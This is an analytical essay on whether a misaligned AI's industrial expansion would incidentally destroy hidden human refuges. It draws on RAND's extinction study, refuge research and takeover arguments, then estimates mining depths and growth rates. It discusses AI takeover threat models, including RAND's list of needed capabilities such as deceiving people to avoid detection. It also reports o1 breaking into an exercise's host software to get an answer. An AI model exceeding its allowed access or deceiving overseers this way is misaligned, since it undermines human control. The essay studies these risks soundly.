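# Would an AI that is not hunting humans still dig up their hidden refuges?

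## Refuges and the disasters they are built to outlast

A refuge is a place where people are unusually likely to survive a global catastrophe, whether or not anyone built it for that purpose. Government bunkers, remote islands, submarines at sea and the forests of peoples who avoid outsiders all count. Most of the literature on refuges deals with passive disasters, which do not search, dig or adapt, such as an asteroid impact, a natural pandemic, or the cold and dark that would follow a nuclear war. Such a disaster can devastate the surface but leave a shelter intact, so the people inside mainly have to wait.

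Artificial intelligence (AI) may not leave them that option. Many researchers worry about misaligned AI, whose goals differ from what its makers intended. If such a system came to control the world's industry and expanded it for its own purposes, it might have no reason to spare the people in refuges, even if it had no wish to harm them. Whether those people would survive is disputed.

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the American research institute RAND, led a study of how AI might cause human extinction. He wrote in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that none of his team's scenarios "could happen by accident". *Wouldn’t AI takeover leave survivors?*, from AISafety.info, a site where specialists and volunteers answer common questions about AI risk, takes the opposite view. It argues that a superintelligence, an AI much more capable than any human at almost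 every task, could grow its industry exponentially once nobody could oppose it. Its power plants and factories might cover the land and scorch it with their heat, and it might eventually take the planet apart for raw material, so survivors would die of the side effects. Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, also lists industrial expansion among several routes to mass death, and Greenblatt expects that it "would kill humans by default".

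Incidental destruction here means the destruction of a refuge by activity that has some other purpose. RAND's conclusion seems to rule it out, but the way the team worked makes it doubtful that they examined it at all.

### What the RAND team tested

RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Its team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, plentiful and dispersed. They then tried to disprove it, counting only the death of every human being as extinction. Vermeer explained in Scientific American that they asked whether an AI's attempt to kill everyone could succeed, not whether an AI would make one. They examined nuclear war, pathogens and deliberate heating of the climate as possible means.

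Some people would survive even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads. The fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland.

Pathogens came closer to causing extinction. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people, and Vermeer thinks that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But the team judged that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens with a lethality near 100 per cent. Isolation would then be the remaining obstacle to extinction, because communities would cut themselves off and the AI would have to go after them one by one. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reproduces passages of the report in which the researchers wrote that they could not tell whether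 this was a likely extinction risk and could not rule it out.

The climate scenario came closest to overturning the hypothesis. People could survive warming from carbon dioxide by moving towards the poles, but industry can make far more powerful greenhouse gases that persist for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of these gases, less than the mass of plastic the world produces in a year, would leave no habitable place on Earth. The researchers called this "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", though they found AI's role in it unclear.

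From the three cases they drew four things that an AI would need:

1. the objective of causing human extinction;
2. control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launch or chemical manufacturing;
3. the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough to avoid detection;
4. the ability to keep running without human maintainers.

The team judged that an AI lacking any one of these would fail. They therefore concluded that extinction in the three scenarios "would not be a plausible outcome unless an actor was intentionally seeking that outcome", which is the closest the report comes to addressing the present question.

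How far does this carry? For warheads and germs it carries a long way. Nobody launches twelve thousand warheads as a by-product of something else, and nobody sprays a virus over an uncontacted tribe while trying to mine copper. The gases are another matter. The researchers' reason for insisting on intent there was that production on such a scale would require hiding it from human observers. That is a fact about the observers and has nothing to do with the chemistry. It matters only while the observers can shut the factories down. Where they cannot, a persistent gas could leak out of an industrial process in the same quantity with nobody, human or machine, intending anything by it. (Whether an AI's industry would in fact emit such gases is a separate matter, on which the study is no guide.)

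Much the same applies to the list of four. An AI that ran its own economy would already have the second and fourth items and would not need deception. It would lack only the objective, and the study cannot show that the objective is necessary because it assumed an attempt at extermination from the start. The means it covered did not include mining, construction or seawater processing. Vermeer's claim about accidents is sound for the scenarios he studied, but it does not rule out incidental destruction.

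The RAND report also observes that if a pandemic killed enough people, the infrastructure on which AI currently depends would almost certainly shut down. Survivors of a failed extermination could then emerge to find that the machines had stopped working. This protection lasts only until industry can maintain itself without people. At that point, the RAND scenarios would also lose most of their resemblance to passive disasters.

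The study remains a reference point. *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (ABC News, September 2026), an Associated Press survey of the main extinction scenarios, cites RAND on nuclear weapons and pathogens. It then describes the fear of misalignment as a fear that AI could cause harm without malice.

### The argument from scattered people

Others share RAND's hypothesis about dispersal. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting exercise whose participants debated such risks, defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors. One participant, whom AISafety.info quotes, thought that perhaps the most common argument there against extinction by AI was that killing all but 5,000 humans is incredibly difficult. An AI would have to kill more than 99.9999 per cent of some eight billion people. Large populations already live in remote and harsh places that a nuclear or biological strike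 might miss. The AI might not bother to kill them, since they would pose no threat unless they began to rebuild civilisation. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's *Extinction of the human species* (2025) also lists among humanity's advantages the fact that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in all the environments where people live.

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Karim Jebari (2014) treats the number and spread of human settlements as a safety factor for the species. In engineering, a safety factor is the margin between the load a structure can carry and the load allowed on it. An engineer who calculates that a bridge can carry 100 tons may allow only 50 tons on it, or 10. This margin helps no matter what causes the trouble.

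The tournament's argument is strong against strikes and diseases, because the attacker has to make a separate effort for each additional group, and the last few groups take the most effort and matter the least. It is weaker against an industry that spreads whether or not people are there. A mine opens in a remote valley because of the ore, and it affects whoever lives there. How well distance protects people therefore depends on coverage, the share of land, rock or seawater that the industry has dug up, processed or surveyed. The argument is nearly as good as it looks when coverage is one per cent, but has little force when coverage is near 100 per cent.

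### Kinds of refuge

Nick Beckstead, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, compiled a useful inventory of what such an industry could run into. In *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* (2015), he found that governments, companies and geography already provide a good deal of what advocates of refuges want to build.

Switzerland has gone furthest, with some 300,000 communal shelters that hold food for four and a half months. By one account, they have room for its entire population of 7.6 million (the figure at the time) and a million more people. The United States spent billions of dollars during the Cold War on bunkers for its government, including Cheyenne Mountain, Mount Weather and Raven Rock, and their full extent is still secret. Another bunker, under the Greenbrier resort in West Virginia, was to house Congress until a journalist exposed it in the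 early 1990s, which led Beckstead to suspect that others have stayed secret.

Private shelters vary more. By 2010, the American firm Radius Engineering had built 1,100 and advertised models that could support 8 to 200 adults for six months to five years. Its competitor Vivos was building three sites for 1,000 people each, with a year of food. Beckstead's rule of thumb is that shelters in general hold no more than about a year's supply. Some of the newer private ones belong to people in the technology business. In *Numerous Billionaires Preparing for End of Society*, Harrison Dupré describes an underground space of roughly 5,000 square feet (about 465 square metres) on Mark Zuckerberg's estate in Hawaii, which Zuckerberg calls a "little shelter". She also writes that Ilya Sutskever, when he was OpenAI's chief scientist, reportedly told colleagues that they would definitely build a bunker before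 releasing artificial general intelligence.

Other refuges did not have to be built. Beckstead cites an estimate of more than 100 largely uncontacted peoples. They have no immunity to many common diseases, but they seldom meet anyone carrying them, and they need no technology to feed themselves. Islands have a natural barrier, though Alexey Turchin and Brian Green point out in *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes* that ships and aircraft can still reach them, and that shelters dug beneath an island or placed underwater nearby would protect people better. A refuge need not be remote. The Society for Risk Analysis' *How Will Humans Survive a Global Catastrophe?* (2022) describes work by Seth Baum and Vanessa Adams, who studied China and Western Australia as successful refuges during the first two years of COVID-19, although China has one of the most connected economies in the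 world.

Jebari's proposal is more demanding than any existing refuge. He wants continuously staffed underground shelters, perhaps in old mines or large natural caves, each with about 150 people aged 18 to 40 who would rotate every year or so. Continuous staffing is needed because people fleeing a microbe with a long incubation period would otherwise bring it in with them. Hydroponic gardens and fish tanks would supply food for decades, a small nuclear reactor would supply power (he mentions a Toshiba design that runs for 30 years without refuelling), and the location would be a state secret. He compares the cost to that of an Ohio-class submarine, which is two billion dollars for a vessel with a crew of 155.

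| Refuge | People | How long it can stay closed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss communal shelters | The whole population | 4.5 months of food | Beckstead |
| Radius private shelters | 8 to 200 each | 6 months to 5 years, as advertised | Beckstead |
| Vivos private shelters | 1,000 each | 1 year of food | Beckstead |
| US nuclear submarines | Over 100 each | More than 90 days under water | Beckstead |
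| Uncontacted peoples | Over 100 groups | No fixed limit; they live off the land | Beckstead |
| Proposed permanent shelter | About 150 | A few decades | Jebari |

The table omits depth because the literature barely covers it. Beckstead gives no depths, and Jebari asks only that the site be underground and far from cities. Actual depths vary widely. A shelter beneath a Swiss apartment block lies a few metres down, while the command centre in Cheyenne Mountain has several hundred metres of granite above it. The omission is understandable, because depth is a leading variable only when the danger can dig, and Beckstead and Jebari had other dangers in mind. Extra rock helps against a direct nuclear hit, but twenty metres already gives all the protection needed against fallout, and a sealed door matters more than rock against a virus.

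### Which catastrophes a refuge helps with

Beckstead is sceptical about building more refuges. He describes a new refuge as a bet that a global catastrophe will occur, that the people in the refuge will survive it, and that they can then help civilisation to recover when people outside could not. Most of the catastrophes he lists fail one of the last two conditions. Earthquakes and hurricanes do too little damage for the refuge to matter. Climate change, supernovae and gamma-ray bursts damage the environment for so long that the people in the refuge would have nothing to come out to. He calls disasters that the people in the refuge would not survive "overkill", and includes runaway AI and alien invasion among them.

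Refuges might therefore be decisive in only a few cases. In a global food crisis after an asteroid impact or a nuclear war, a secret, well-stocked refuge might be the only place where hungry neighbours did not force the occupants to share too little food among too many people. In a social collapse, a group with people, tools and food in one place might organise itself better than scattered survivors. Beckstead somewhat doubts even these cases, because grain silos hold far more food than bunkers and pre-human ancestors survived supervolcanic eruptions without bunkers. The closest precedent is the Toba eruption about 74,000 years ago.

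Jebari is more hopeful because his case requires less knowledge of the future. He worries about what he calls black swan extinction events, which nobody has foreseen, and wants barriers against them that do not depend on the nature of the threat or on one another. Beckstead argues that nearly all the known candidates do too much or too little damage for refuges to help, or else work through hunger and collapse, and that unforeseen ones probably follow the same pattern, though neither he nor Jebari can prove his view. Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015), in *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes*, take a position between the two, holding that well-designed refuges could carry a small population through a range of catastrophes. Their ideal is surface independence, complete isolation from the Earth's surface, which a refuge could achieve underground, under water or in space.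 More recently, *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed which regions are most resilient to nuclear war, near-Earth objects, large eruptions and other such catastrophes, which suggests that the field still focuses mainly on passive disasters.

Beckstead argues in one sentence that alien invasion and runaway AI involve "very powerful hostile forces", which would have little trouble destroying any survivors. This is plausible if the AI is hostile. RAND's researchers also assumed a hostile AI but were more optimistic, because they doubted that it could find and kill everyone. Neither analysis covers an AI that is simply pursuing other goals, which has the power that worried Beckstead but not the motive that RAND's researchers thought indispensable.

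### Waiting out a danger

To survive a passive disaster in a refuge, people need a shell that keeps the danger out, such as rock and concrete against blast or closed doors against infection. They also need supplies that outlast the danger, and the outside has to become habitable again.

One example is the cobalt bomb, a hypothetical weapon that both Beckstead and Jebari discuss. Its casing would turn into cobalt-60, which loses half its radioactivity every 5.26 years. Jebari estimates that contaminated ground would stay lethal for about 60 years, by which time the radiation would have halved a little over eleven times, to roughly 1/2,700 of its initial strength. A Swiss shelter with four and a half months of food would run out long before then, however strong its walls. Jebari's shelter, which has gardens and a reactor, might last long enough. Beckstead reports that nobody is publicly known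 to have built such a bomb and that covering the Earth evenly would be very hard. Nuclear winter would also be temporary. *Islands, nuclear winter, and trade disruption* explains that soot, sulphur dioxide or dust enters the stratosphere, spreads around the world and blocks sunlight. The material eventually settles and the light returns.

An expanding industry puts all three conditions in doubt. Excavation can break a shell that would withstand any shock wave. The stores have to outlast an economy, which has no tendency to shrink over time the way soot clears from the air. And machinery may cover the surface that the survivors hope to return to.

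A little mathematics shows how large the difference is. Let h(t) be the danger to a refuge at time t, as a chance of destruction per year. In a short interval dt the refuge survives with probability 1 − h(t)dt, and multiplying all these small survival chances together gives

S = exp(−H),

where S is the chance that the refuge is still there and H is the danger summed over the whole time, the integral of h(t). What decides the outcome is whether H levels off or keeps climbing.

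A fading danger might start at 0.1 a year and decay with a time constant of 5 years, falling to about 37 per cent of its previous level every five years. Its sum over time, H, never exceeds 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, so the chance of survival never falls below exp(−0.5), or about 61 per cent. A growing danger might start a thousand times smaller, at 0.0001 a year, and double every year. After T years its sum is H = 0.0001 × (2^T − 1)/ln 2, which has no upper limit. These numbers are illustrations, not estimates of any real disaster or AI.

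| Years in the refuge | Survival, fading danger | Survival, growing danger |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 73% | over 99% |
| 10 | 65% | 86% |
| 12 | 63% | 55% |
| 15 | 62% | about 1% |
| 30 | 61% | practically nil |

The people under the growing danger are better off for more than a decade. After ten quiet years they could reasonably conclude that they had picked a good spot, but four or five years later they are almost certainly dead.

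Improving the refuge also has very different effects against the two dangers. If better construction halves the danger at every moment, it raises the eventual chance of survival against the fading danger from 61 to 78 per cent, but against the growing danger it adds only one year. A tenfold safety factor of the kind that Jebari recommends for bridges adds a little over three. Adding refuges helps no more against the growing danger than strengthening them does. With a hundred refuges whose fates are independent, the chance that at least one survives is still 59 per cent after 15 years, but a single refuge has the same chance after just under 12, and by the sixteenth year the chance for the hundred is below 1 per cent. The tournament's argument about scattered people therefore works well for dangers that fade, but scattering people gains only a short delay against a danger that keeps doubling.

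The outcome then depends on whether the industry would keep doubling, and no physical process does so forever. AISafety.info places the limit at the matter and energy of the solar system, which the industry would reach far too late to save anyone on Earth. Several things could stop the growth sooner. The industry might exhaust what it wants from the upper crust and find deeper rock not worth mining. Its energy use, all of which ends up as heat, might reach the rate at which the planet can radiate heat into space. It might do its further growing off the Earth. People or other AIs might halt it partway. Or it might leave exclusion zones, blocks of ground or sea that it leaves alone so that the people in them survive. Greenblatt guesses that preserving the Earth would take less than a billionth of such an AI's resources, so even slight goodwill might be enough for the AI to do it, unless it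 was too impatient to accept the delay.

How the growth stops also matters. If the danger in the example levels off after ten years, at about 0.1 a year, the refuge is likely to last longer, but its chance of survival still falls toward zero, halving roughly every seven years. For H to stay finite, the danger has to fall away again, as it would if the digging ended. A refuge whose position is unrelated to where the industry digs would then have a chance of survival equal to one minus the final coverage at its depth. The 1 per cent in the table corresponds to an industry that has dug through 99 per cent of the ground. An industry that stopped at a tenth of the ground would leave nine such refuges in ten unbroken, however fast it had grown.

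## Where an expanding AI industry would get its materials

How much ground an AI industry would dig up depends on which materials it needs and where it can get them most easily. Mines today take up a tiny share of the land because the metals people want are concentrated in a few unusual places. An AI with no interest in people might keep mining such places on a larger scale. It might also mine ordinary rock, or move most of its work to the asteroids and leave the Earth only partly mined.

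### Earth or space

Nearly all the matter and energy in the solar system lies outside the Earth, so some people hope that an AI would go elsewhere. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replies in *But why would the AI kill us?* that it would not have to choose. He argues that an AI indifferent to humanity would take any resource that yields more than the AI uses up in taking it. If that is true of the Earth as well as the rest of the solar system, "it can just harvest both".

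His example is living matter. He recalls, without having checked, that burning a square metre of the biosphere gives about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. The figure holds up. In 2018 Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo estimated that the Earth's organisms contain some 550 billion tonnes of carbon, which means about 7 kilograms of dry matter for each square metre of land. Burning that would release around 130 megajoules (MJ), against 17 MJ from a day of good sunshine. The whole biosphere is therefore worth roughly a week of the sunlight that falls on land. That is a small prize, though a hurried industry might take it all the same. (Soares also thinks an AI would want to stop survivors from building a rival, but that would make the destruction deliberate.)

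Soares's rule is right for an AI with machines to spare. A growing industry has no spare machines, because any excavator digging poor rock could be digging rich ore instead. It will move to the poor rock only when the better places run out. The rule therefore describes what an AI would dig up if growth went on long enough, but not the order in which it would dig. The order matters to people in a refuge because growth may stop before the machines reach them.

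*So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website for the book by Soares and MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes an AI that "consumes the Earth for resources" as the most likely outcome. It does not specify which resources, and biomass is a poor guide to the rest because it burns, unlike granite.

### Sunlight and granite

Yudkowsky also replies to the claim that the solar system is big enough for everyone. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, he imagines superintelligences building a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors around the Sun. Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light (πR² / (4πd²), where R is Earth's radius and d its distance from the Sun), so leaving a gap for that light would lose the builders that fraction of their energy. The same fraction of the 170 billion dollars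 belonging to Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, is 77 dollars, and Arnault does not give 77 dollars to everyone who wants it. Yudkowsky argues that superintelligences would likewise need a reason to give up the sunlight, however small the share.

Trade would not give a superintelligence a reason to leave the Earth's resources to people. Economists since Ricardo have known that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but Yudkowsky points out that this assumes both parties go on existing. Horses could still pull carts after the car arrived, but their work was no longer always worth the cost of their hay. If a superintelligence can produce more with the Earth's sunlight than people can offer in return for it, it gains more by taking the sunlight than by trading with them.

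All this assumes that at least one superintelligence wants all the energy it can get, a premise Yudkowsky admits needs its own defence. He argues that companies train their systems to be persistent because persistent systems solve harder problems. In one hacking exercise, for example, the target machine had failed to start, so OpenAI's o1 model found a way into the software hosting the exercise, started a new copy of the target and had it print the answer. This is good evidence of persistence within a task, but it doesn't show that an AI would want unlimited resources, because the task ended once o1 had its answer. Yudkowsky's other argument, that even a lazy AI might find it easiest to build a successor that isn't lazy, comes closer to showing that.

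Even if the premise is granted, the argument is stronger for sunlight than for rock. A shell around the Sun would capture the Earth's share of sunlight unless its builders arranged otherwise, so they would have to give something up to spare the Earth. Leaving a cubic kilometre of granite alone takes no effort, while using it means blasting, hauling and crushing 2.7 billion tonnes. An indifferent AI would need a reason to dig it up, just as Arnault needs a reason to part with his 77 dollars. Soares and Yudkowsky make a good case that the Earth would get no special exemption, but whether its ordinary rock is worth mining depends on geology and the price of energy.

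### Ore and ordinary rock

According to a standard 2003 estimate by the geochemists Roberta Rudnick and Shan Gao, the continental crust is almost half oxygen by weight, with about 28 per cent silicon, 8 per cent aluminium and 5 per cent iron. Most other metals that industry uses are present only in traces. Ore is rock in which a natural process has raised the share of a useful element, and the increase needed varies enormously.

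| Metal | Share of average crust | Share of typical ore | Ore is richer by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium | 8% | about 25% | 3 times |
| Iron | 5% | 30–65% | 6–12 times |
| Copper | 0.0027% | about 0.5% | 185 times |
| Nickel | 0.006% | 0.8–3% | 140–500 times |
| Gold | 0.00000013% | about 0.0001% | 770 times |

A cubic kilometre of average crust contains about 230 million tonnes of aluminium, or three years of world production, but only 73,000 tonnes of copper, or a little more than a day's production.

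Poor rock costs more energy because the machines have to dig and grind all of it to get at the metal. The energy for a kilogram of metal is roughly

E = c/g + s,

where c is the energy to dig and grind a kilogram of rock, g is the grade (the metal's share of the rock) and s is the energy for smelting and refining. Only the first term depends on the grade, since a mill turns rich and poor ore into much the same concentrate. With a round figure of 0.1 MJ for c, copper ore at 2 per cent, the usual grade in 1900, takes 5 MJ of digging and grinding per kilogram of copper. Today's ore at 0.5 per cent takes 20 MJ, and average crust would take 3,700 MJ. The real increase is somewhat steeper, because the mineral grains in poor ore tend to be smaller and need finer grinding.

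For copper in average crust, even 3,700 MJ is far too low. In 1976 the Yale geologist Brian Skinner argued that scarce metals occur in two forms. A little of each metal is in minerals of its own, such as copper sulphide, and a mill can grind these grains free and float them off. The rest is held as single atoms inside the crystals of common silicate minerals, and can be extracted only by breaking down the whole rock chemically. Skinner called the gap between the two the mineralogical barrier. Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, puts the barrier for copper at a grade of around 0.1 per cent, and the increase in energy needed to cross it at 100 to 1,000 times, in an appendix to the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). Iron, aluminium, silicon, magnesium, titanium and manganese have no such barrier.

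Mining and refining a kilogram of copper now takes about 50 MJ. If it took 100 to 1,000 times as much, producing the 23 million tonnes the world now produces each year would take between a fifth as much and twice as much energy as humanity consumes.

Also in 1976, H. E. Goeller of Oak Ridge National Laboratory and Alvin Weinberg, its former director, were much more optimistic in an article called *The Age of Substitutability*. They argued that a society with enough energy could live more or less indefinitely on materials that will never run out, such as iron, aluminium, magnesium, glass and cement. Their main exceptions were phosphorus, fossil hydrocarbons and a few trace elements.

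Skinner's account of why nobody would want to extract copper from granite is compatible with Goeller and Weinberg's account of why it would be unnecessary. Aluminium wire carries the same current as copper wire at half the weight, and smelting a kilogram of aluminium takes about 54 MJ of electricity. Replacing a kilogram of copper therefore takes some 27 MJ of smelting, against 5,000 MJ or more to get the copper out of common rock. An AI trying to save energy would switch to aluminium long before it had to extract copper from common rock.

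Metals with unusual properties are harder to substitute. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculated that extracting today's supply of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the world economy. That is plausible, since mines produce about 3,300 tonnes of gold a year, and extracting that much from average crust would mean processing 2.5 trillion tonnes of rock.

An industry that needs scarce metals has no reason to dig around a bunker in barren granite. If it instead needs aluminium, silicon and iron, it can dig almost anywhere, so the lack of ore no longer protects the bunker. But it has little reason to dig deep, because granite has much the same composition at ten metres as at five hundred, and the top layer is the easiest to mine.

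### Materials that lead deep and materials that lead wide

Binder goes through the metals one at a time, mostly using United States Geological Survey figures. He warns that he wrote the appendices with heavy AI assistance and that they are less polished than his main text. Iron, aluminium and manganese are plentiful at every size of economy he considers. Even in an economy ten times the size of today's, mining a tonne of iron or aluminium would take only 1.4 times as much equipment as it does now.

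Mining for several metals would spread across more land rather than go deeper. Bauxite, the ore of aluminium, forms in a weathered layer near the surface, and so do the laterites that now supply most nickel. Nickel output is unusually hard to expand because the richest tenth of deposits holds less than 2 per cent of the known resource, so it can grow only by mining poorer ones. Dysprosium, which keeps strong magnets working at high temperatures, comes mainly from clays in southern China and Myanmar. To get enough of it, miners would have to extract 50 to 100 times its mass in other rare earths.

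An expanding AI industry would have to mine deeper for copper, the platinum metals and coal. Binder estimates that the grade of marginal copper ore would fall to 0.37 per cent in an economy twice today's size and to 0.25 per cent in one five times as large. At ten times, it would be near 0.15 per cent, close to the barrier, and each tonne of copper would take about 670 tonnes of rock instead of 200. The platinum metals come from three districts, in South Africa, Russia and Zimbabwe, so there are very few places where they are mined at depth. Coal mines in China already average 600 metres deep, about the same as the command centre in Cheyenne Mountain, and get 15 metres deeper every year. Over half of the country's remaining coal lies below 1,000 metres.

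Falling ore grades also make old mines, a popular choice of refuge, unsafe from an expanding AI industry. Jebari suggested them as sites for his permanent shelters, and they would work well against a virus. But miners usually abandon a mine when the remaining ore is too poor to mine at a profit, and an industry using ore with 0.15 per cent copper would return to extract it.

In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates how much metal a very large industry would need. He designs a stripped-down solar power system and calculates what it would take to cover all the world's land with it. The system would supply 6 petawatts, over 300 times the 18 terawatts he uses as the present scale. In the table below, reserves are deposits worth mining today, and resources also include poorer ones.

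| Metal | Needed to cover all land (million tonnes) | Reserves | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 164,000 | 87,000 | at least 260,000 |
| Copper | 5,300 | 980 | 1,500 |
| Nickel | 1,500 | 140 | at least 350 |
| Tin | 74 | 6 | no figure |

The copper needed is more than three times the listed resource, although estimates that include undiscovered deposits reach 5 to 6 billion tonnes, which is just about enough. If all of it came from ore containing 0.15 per cent copper, the mines would have to process about 1,300 cubic kilometres of rock. That is a huge excavation by human standards, but the panels would alter far more of the surface, since they would cover every field and forest on Earth.

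### How fast the demand could double

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates how quickly an economy could grow if robots and AI did all the work. He starts from input-output tables, in which the American government records what every industry buys from every other. Let x be the list of all industries' outputs, A the inputs they use up per unit of output, D the replacement of worn-out equipment and K the equipment they hold. If people consume nothing and the economy grows at rate g, then

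x = Ax + Dx + gKx.

The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the highest growth rate, g, that such an economy can sustain. Its doubling time is ln 2 divided by g. Binder assumes full automation but no other new technology, and a cost of $30,000 per robot.

| What doubles | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Automated economy, everything reinvested, delays and dearer fuel and ore included | 9 to 14 months |
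| The same, with some output consumed | 1.2 to 2.2 years |
| Solar power system alone, with future technology | 10 days to a month |

Only the last row relies on technology that nobody has yet built at scale. It is an upper limit on how fast power supply could grow, and Binder says robots and chips might well take longer. The first two rows describe an economy that already has the right mix of mines and factories. Binder expects the first doubling of total production from today's economy to take several years.

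Other estimates that assume full automation also put the doubling time at about a year. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill describe an "industrial explosion" in three phases. AI first directs human workers, then robots build more robots, and finally machines assemble products atom by atom. They also discuss the case for weekly doubling. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, also from Forethought, estimates that solar power on Earth could raise the economy's energy capture about 3,000 times, and that solar power in space could raise it by a further factor of a billion. That is between 11 and 12 doublings on Earth and another 30 in space. Binder's land-covering panels would come after only 8 or 9 doublings from today's power supply, and the tenfold economy that strains the copper supply would come after little more than 3.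 At one doubling a year, an automated economy as large as today's would reach the copper limit in its fourth year.

Poor ore would hardly slow the industry's growth. Binder finds that if copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed 20 times as much equipment, the growth rate would drop from 0.79 to 0.75 a year. He goes no higher, but in his results each extra multiple of mining equipment adds about 0.26 per cent to the doubling time. If that pattern held, the doubling time would rise from about 11 months to 13 at 100 times the equipment, and to a little over 3 years at 1,000 times. The true delay would be longer, because this leaves out the energy needed to break down the rock. An AI could probably still extract copper from granite and keep growing, but the comparison with aluminium suggests that it would rarely want to.

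Critics question these forecasts on several grounds. After Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, the person who reposted the interview on a forum commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. That is fair, since Binder's figures are explicitly maximum rates. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviewed the main objections and found most of them unlikely to be decisive, but it left the question of physical bottlenecks open and concluded that high confidence was unwarranted. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* predicts that AI will speed up growth, but by orders of magnitude less than enthusiasts expect.

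Readers of Binder's series raised two more objections. One thought advanced chip factories might be too complex to double every year. Binder answered that chips are a small part of the equipment required, but this does not quite settle whether money can shorten the long lead times. Another reader asked who would be buying a car every other day. That objection applies to an economy that serves human customers, but an AI pursuing its own goals would use the output itself.

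technosphere.blog's *On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth* (2025) argues that faster growth means more energy and more material passing through the economy, and that physical limits would soon tighten. The heat left over from all that energy use may well set the ceiling. But an economy doesn't have to grow forever to reach a refuge, and a few hundredfold is already enough to carpet the continents.

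### Scrap, the Moon and the asteroids

Recycling can replace mining in an economy of constant size, but it supplies little of the material for one that is growing fast. If products last L years and production doubles every T years, this year's scrap comes from the much smaller production of L years ago. Even with perfect recycling, scrap can supply only a share 2^(−L/T) of this year's material. If products last 20 years, that share is 55 per cent when production grows by 3 per cent a year, but about one part in a million when it doubles every year. Once growth stops, mines need only replace the material that recycling fails to recover, so mining would drop to a low level even if the industry stayed enormous.

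A growing AI industry would still have a use for the scrap people left behind. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, some 800 million tonnes, equal to 35 years of mining at the current rate. Most of it is in buildings, cables and machines, close to the surface and already refined. Salvage machines would come to towns early, and a shelter a few metres under a Swiss apartment block would be in their way long before anything threatened a bunker in the mountains.

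Space has plenty of metal, but gravity makes it awkward to combine with metal from the Earth. Leaving the Earth takes a speed of 11.2 kilometres a second, which means a kinetic energy of about 63 MJ per kilogram. This is slightly more than the electricity needed to smelt a kilogram of aluminium, and chemical rockets use at least ten times as much because they have to lift their own fuel. Escaping takes only 9 MJ per kilogram from Mercury, 2.8 from the Moon and practically nothing from most asteroids.

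The launch energy would not stop an AI from shipping the Earth's rock into space. A kilogram of solar collector spread over a square metre, at the Earth's distance from the Sun and 25 per cent efficiency, would produce 340 watts and collect the 63 MJ needed to launch it in about two days. If the launch took ten times as much energy, this would still take only three weeks. By Soares's rule, Earth rock is therefore worth launching. But the Moon has aluminium, silicon and iron that could be launched with less than a twentieth of the energy, and its mass is more than three times that of the Earth's continental crust. A space industry would have to be very large before it needed rock from Earth.

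Asteroids are most useful for metals that are scarce in Earth's crust. When the young Earth melted, most of its nickel and platinum metals sank into the core with the iron. Primitive meteorites, which come from asteroids that never melted, contain nearly 200 times as much nickel as the crust and over 10,000 times as much iridium. Earth is a richer source of copper, because hot water concentrated it into ores. These meteorites contain only about a fortieth as much copper as the ore mined today. Mercury has an immense iron core and receives more than six times as much sunlight as Earth, but the iron lies under some 400 kilometres of rock.

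While growth is fast, distance matters more than gravity. If the industry doubles every T years, metal that arrives after a delay of τ years is worth 2^(−τ/T) as much to it as metal it could use today. With yearly doubling, a two-year trip from an asteroid cuts the value to a quarter. With monthly doubling, it cuts the value to one part in 17 million. The Moon is only about three days away, but the industry would first have to build factories there. Earth already has the machines. The faster the industry grows, the more it will prefer terrestrial rock, even rock that an AI in no hurry would have no reason to mine.

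The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on *But why would the AI kill us?*, also thinks haste is the greater danger. He finds it much more plausible that people would die because the by-products of rapid industrialisation wrecked the climate than because a shell built around the Sun blocked its light. A single AI in full control would lose almost nothing by going slower. If several AIs were competing for the solar system, a lead of a few days could win one of them a much larger share, so waiting to get materials from the Moon would put any of them at too great a disadvantage.

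## How far mining must spread before it reaches hidden shelters

An AI industry could reach a refuge by digging up all the ground, or by opening so many mines that one hit it by chance. How long either would take depends on how deep people can live, how much rock surrounds them and how fast the digging grows. The sources below include measurements of all three but no estimates of the time, so the calculations that follow are rough and rest on the assumptions stated with them.

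### How deep people can live

In most places the crust warms by 25 to 30 °C for every kilometre of depth. If the ground near the surface averages 15 °C, rock one kilometre down is 40 to 45 °C, and rock four kilometres down is hotter than boiling water.

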